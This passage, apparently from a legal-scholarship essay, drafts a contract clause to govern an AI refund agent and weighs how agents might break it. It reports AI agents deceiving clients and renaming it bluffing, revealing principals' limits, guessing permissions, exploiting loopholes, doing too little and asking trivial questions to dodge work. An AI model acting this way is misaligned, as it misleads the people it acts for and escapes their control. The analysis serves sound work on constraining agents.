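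An efforts clause with limits on means instead first removes the options the agent must not use, whatever their chance of success. A limit of four messages excludes flooding, and a ban on claiming to be someone else excludes impersonation. Neither limit depends on estimates like those in the table, so impersonation would remain forbidden even if it always worked.

Once the limits are in place, a maximizer and a satisficer with a 70 per cent threshold both choose formal escalation, so the limits matter more here than the choice between maximizing and satisficing. That choice still matters when the drafter forgets a limit. For example, the agent might find the store manager's home number and ring during dinner, with an 88 per cent chance of success and without sending any messages or telling any lies. A maximizer would make the call and a satisficer might. An honest consumer adviser wouldn't,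 so a clause that uses such an adviser as its standard rules out the call without mentioning it.

The yardstick also sets a minimum level of effort. A satisficer with a 55 per cent threshold could stop after one letter, but a competent adviser would normally use the retailer's complaints procedure before giving up.

### A clause for the refund agent

The following clause is short enough for a prompt. Most of its parts come from the cases or the Restatement of Agency.

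| Part | Wording | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Seek a $480 refund to the customer's card for the faulty camera. | A duty of effort, as in UNIDROIT article 5.1.4 |
| Yardstick | Take all the reasonable steps that a competent, honest consumer adviser would take on a claim of this size, counting costs to the customer and to others. Prepare each step as carefully as you can. At least send a letter and, if the retailer refuses or ignores it for 14 days, make a formal complaint. | Article 5.1.4; section 8.08 on skill; *Rhodia* on specified steps |
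| Budget | You must not spend more than $10 or send more than four messages, including through other agents. | Section 8.09 on authority |
| Prohibited means | You must not claim to be anyone else, say anything you believe is false, make threats, reveal the lowest offer the customer would accept, or use a channel the retailer does not provide for complaints. | The bar on unlawful acts; sections 8.09 and 8.10 |
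| When to consult | You may accept $470 or more. Ask before accepting between $400 and $470 or anything other than money, before going to court, and before any step these terms do not clearly allow. If you get no answer, do not take the step. Never accept less than $400. | *Hexion* and *EDI*; section 8.09 |
| When to stop | Stop when the customer has the money or tells you to stop, when no permitted step has a real chance of working, when the customer would clearly no longer want you to act, or after 60 days. | *The Talisman* and *Yewbelle*; section 3.09 |
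| What to report | List what you did, what the customer received, what is missing and anything you did that may have broken these terms. | Section 8.11; the Singapore guidelines on proof |

The budget is worded as "must not" because an efforts clause normally sets only a minimum. The ban on false identity describes the act instead of forbidding "deception" in general, because a claim to be someone else is harder to rename. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents admitted deceiving the client but defended it as necessary to win, or renamed it "bluffing" or "negotiation skill".

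The list for consultation includes going to court because "formal escalation" has no obvious upper limit. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines an AI agent that pays for market data, never receives it, and either demands a refund or files a lawsuit. A lawsuit over a camera could cost the customer more than $480.

Commercial contracts already contain duties to consult. A merger agreement in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for testing language models, lets a company depart from its usual business when something unforeseen happens, but it must first use commercially reasonable efforts to notify and consult the buyer, if practicable. The draft clause is stricter because it forbids the action if nobody answers. A refund can usually wait for an answer, while a company facing an emergency may have to act before it can reach the buyer.

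The stopping rule about the customer's wishes comes from section 3.09 of the Restatement. As Kolt explains, an agent loses its authority when it should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to its acting. If the customer emails the agent to say that the camera works after all, the agent should drop the claim without waiting for an order to stop.

### An unforeseen obstacle and a partial refund

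Suppose the retailer's complaint form requires the sender to tick a box saying "I am the account holder". The clause doesn't mention forms, but ticking the box would still break the ban on claiming to be someone else, even though that person is the agent's customer. If the retailer also accepts complaints by email, the agent should email. Otherwise it should ask the customer to tick the box herself.

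The result is less attractive if the deadline is tonight and the customer is on a long flight. The agent has to let the claim lapse, even though she would probably have agreed to it. She loses a chance at $480 so that the agent never has to guess what she would permit. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models made such guesses and attacked real companies. The customer can reduce this risk of loss by authorizing the agent in advance to submit forms on her behalf, with a note saying that the agent submitted them.

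Now suppose the retailer offers $472 and keeps $8 for postage. The agent may accept, because the customer has decided that anything from $470 is close enough. It should report that the refund was $8 short, since substantial performance is still less than full performance. If the retailer instead offers a $480 store voucher, the agent has to ask the customer. The voucher matches the full amount, but she gets nothing from it if she never shops there again. Like the euros in *MUR*, it is a substitute that she is free to accept or refuse.

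Models may not follow such a clause reliably. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. Each agent had one threshold for accepting an offer by itself and another for the worst deal it could ever accept, and it had to ask about anything in between. In some of the 1,764 scenarios, an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final and that no appeal existed. In a tenth of them, the right result was to walk away.

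A simple rule-based program succeeded without breaking a duty in 92 per cent of the test scenarios. It shared useful evidence, escalated when the other side refused to move and asked when required. Too little effort and too much pressure both did badly. Programs that never shared evidence or escalated succeeded this way in at most 15 per cent of scenarios, and a program that never conceded anything did so in 13 per cent, because the other side nearly always walked out.

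The 17 language models that Liu tested ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, and 48 per cent of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty. Many revealed the principal's limit. When Liu made the careful program reveal the limit in one added sentence of its messages, its average gain fell from 70 per cent of the amount available to nothing, which is why the draft clause forbids revealing it. Liu tried to improve one model, but neither different prompts nor a guard written in code helped much. The models had downloadable weights and ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better. But the results are a good reason not to rely on the clause's wording alone.

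### Would a capable agent exploit the wording?

Someone who worries about powerful optimizers will object that any clause gives an agent loopholes to look for. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could meet every term and still book a useless trip.

The draft clause has a similar gap, because it lets the agent accept $470 or more without asking. If the retailer offers the full $480 on condition that the customer gives up any injury claim, and the battery later catches fire, she has lost far more than the price of the camera. Adding "with no conditions attached" would close this gap, but the drafter has probably missed another.

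Blycha and colleagues suggest pairing a standard with a rule. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and also contact its principal five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. The software enforces the rule exactly, and a person or another AI system can check the same purchase against the broader standard. In the refund clause, the broader standard is the comparison with an honest adviser. An honest adviser who read the injury condition would ask the customer about it, whatever the $470 figure seemed to allow.

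That works if the agent, or whoever checks its work, applies the standard in good faith. Training can make this more or less likely. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for each refund and nothing otherwise. Formal escalation then earns 0.75 points on average and impersonation earns 0.95. For escalation to score higher, the expected penalty for impersonation has to exceed 0.20 points. If the developer catches 5 per cent of impersonations, it must deduct more than four points for each one it catches, because 0.05 × 4 = 0.20.

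The developer could also reduce the reward for refunds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, because rewarding scores would encourage teachers to neglect skills that the tests don't measure. An agent that earns most of its score for sound conduct has less to gain from getting a refund by fraud.

If an agent is nevertheless looking for loopholes, the terms that software can enforce offer the most protection. A mail system can block a fifth message however the agent interprets the word "message", but it can't check whether the agent believes what it wrote in the first four. A human promisor who exploits a gap risks a judge's disapproval, but few customers would take a refund agent's conduct to court. The objection therefore succeeds if the clause is offered as a safeguard against a hostile agent, but it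 is less damaging if the clause is meant to tell a cooperative agent what the customer wants.

### Would the clause excuse an idle one?

All these limits could also make it easy for an agent to do too little. An agent could send one weak letter, decide that nothing else has a real chance of working, and report that it made reasonable efforts. Sellers make the same complaint about buyers who neglect their earnouts.

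Kolt writes that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence. But an AI agent can stop too early even when it gains nothing by stopping, so the draft requires a letter and a formal complaint and leaves only the rest to judgment. The agent could still meet the first requirement with a three-line letter, but the customer could see this if the agent attached copies of its messages to its report.

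Asking questions can also be a way to avoid work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign that its goals match the human's, but that counting its questions would be a poor measure, because a system could ask about harmless choices and keep quiet about important ones. An agent that asks the customer to approve every punctuation change has not been diligent either. The clause lists the decisions the customer wants to make, so she can tell whether the agent asked about those.

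Based on the figures in the table, an agent that stops after the letter costs the customer an average of $72 ($360 minus $288). Impersonating an employee would raise the expected refund by $96, but it could bring a fraud investigation. Too little effort is also easier to correct than too much. If the report shows that the agent never made the formal complaint, the customer can tell it to make one, and as long as the deadline hasn't passed, she has lost only a few weeks.
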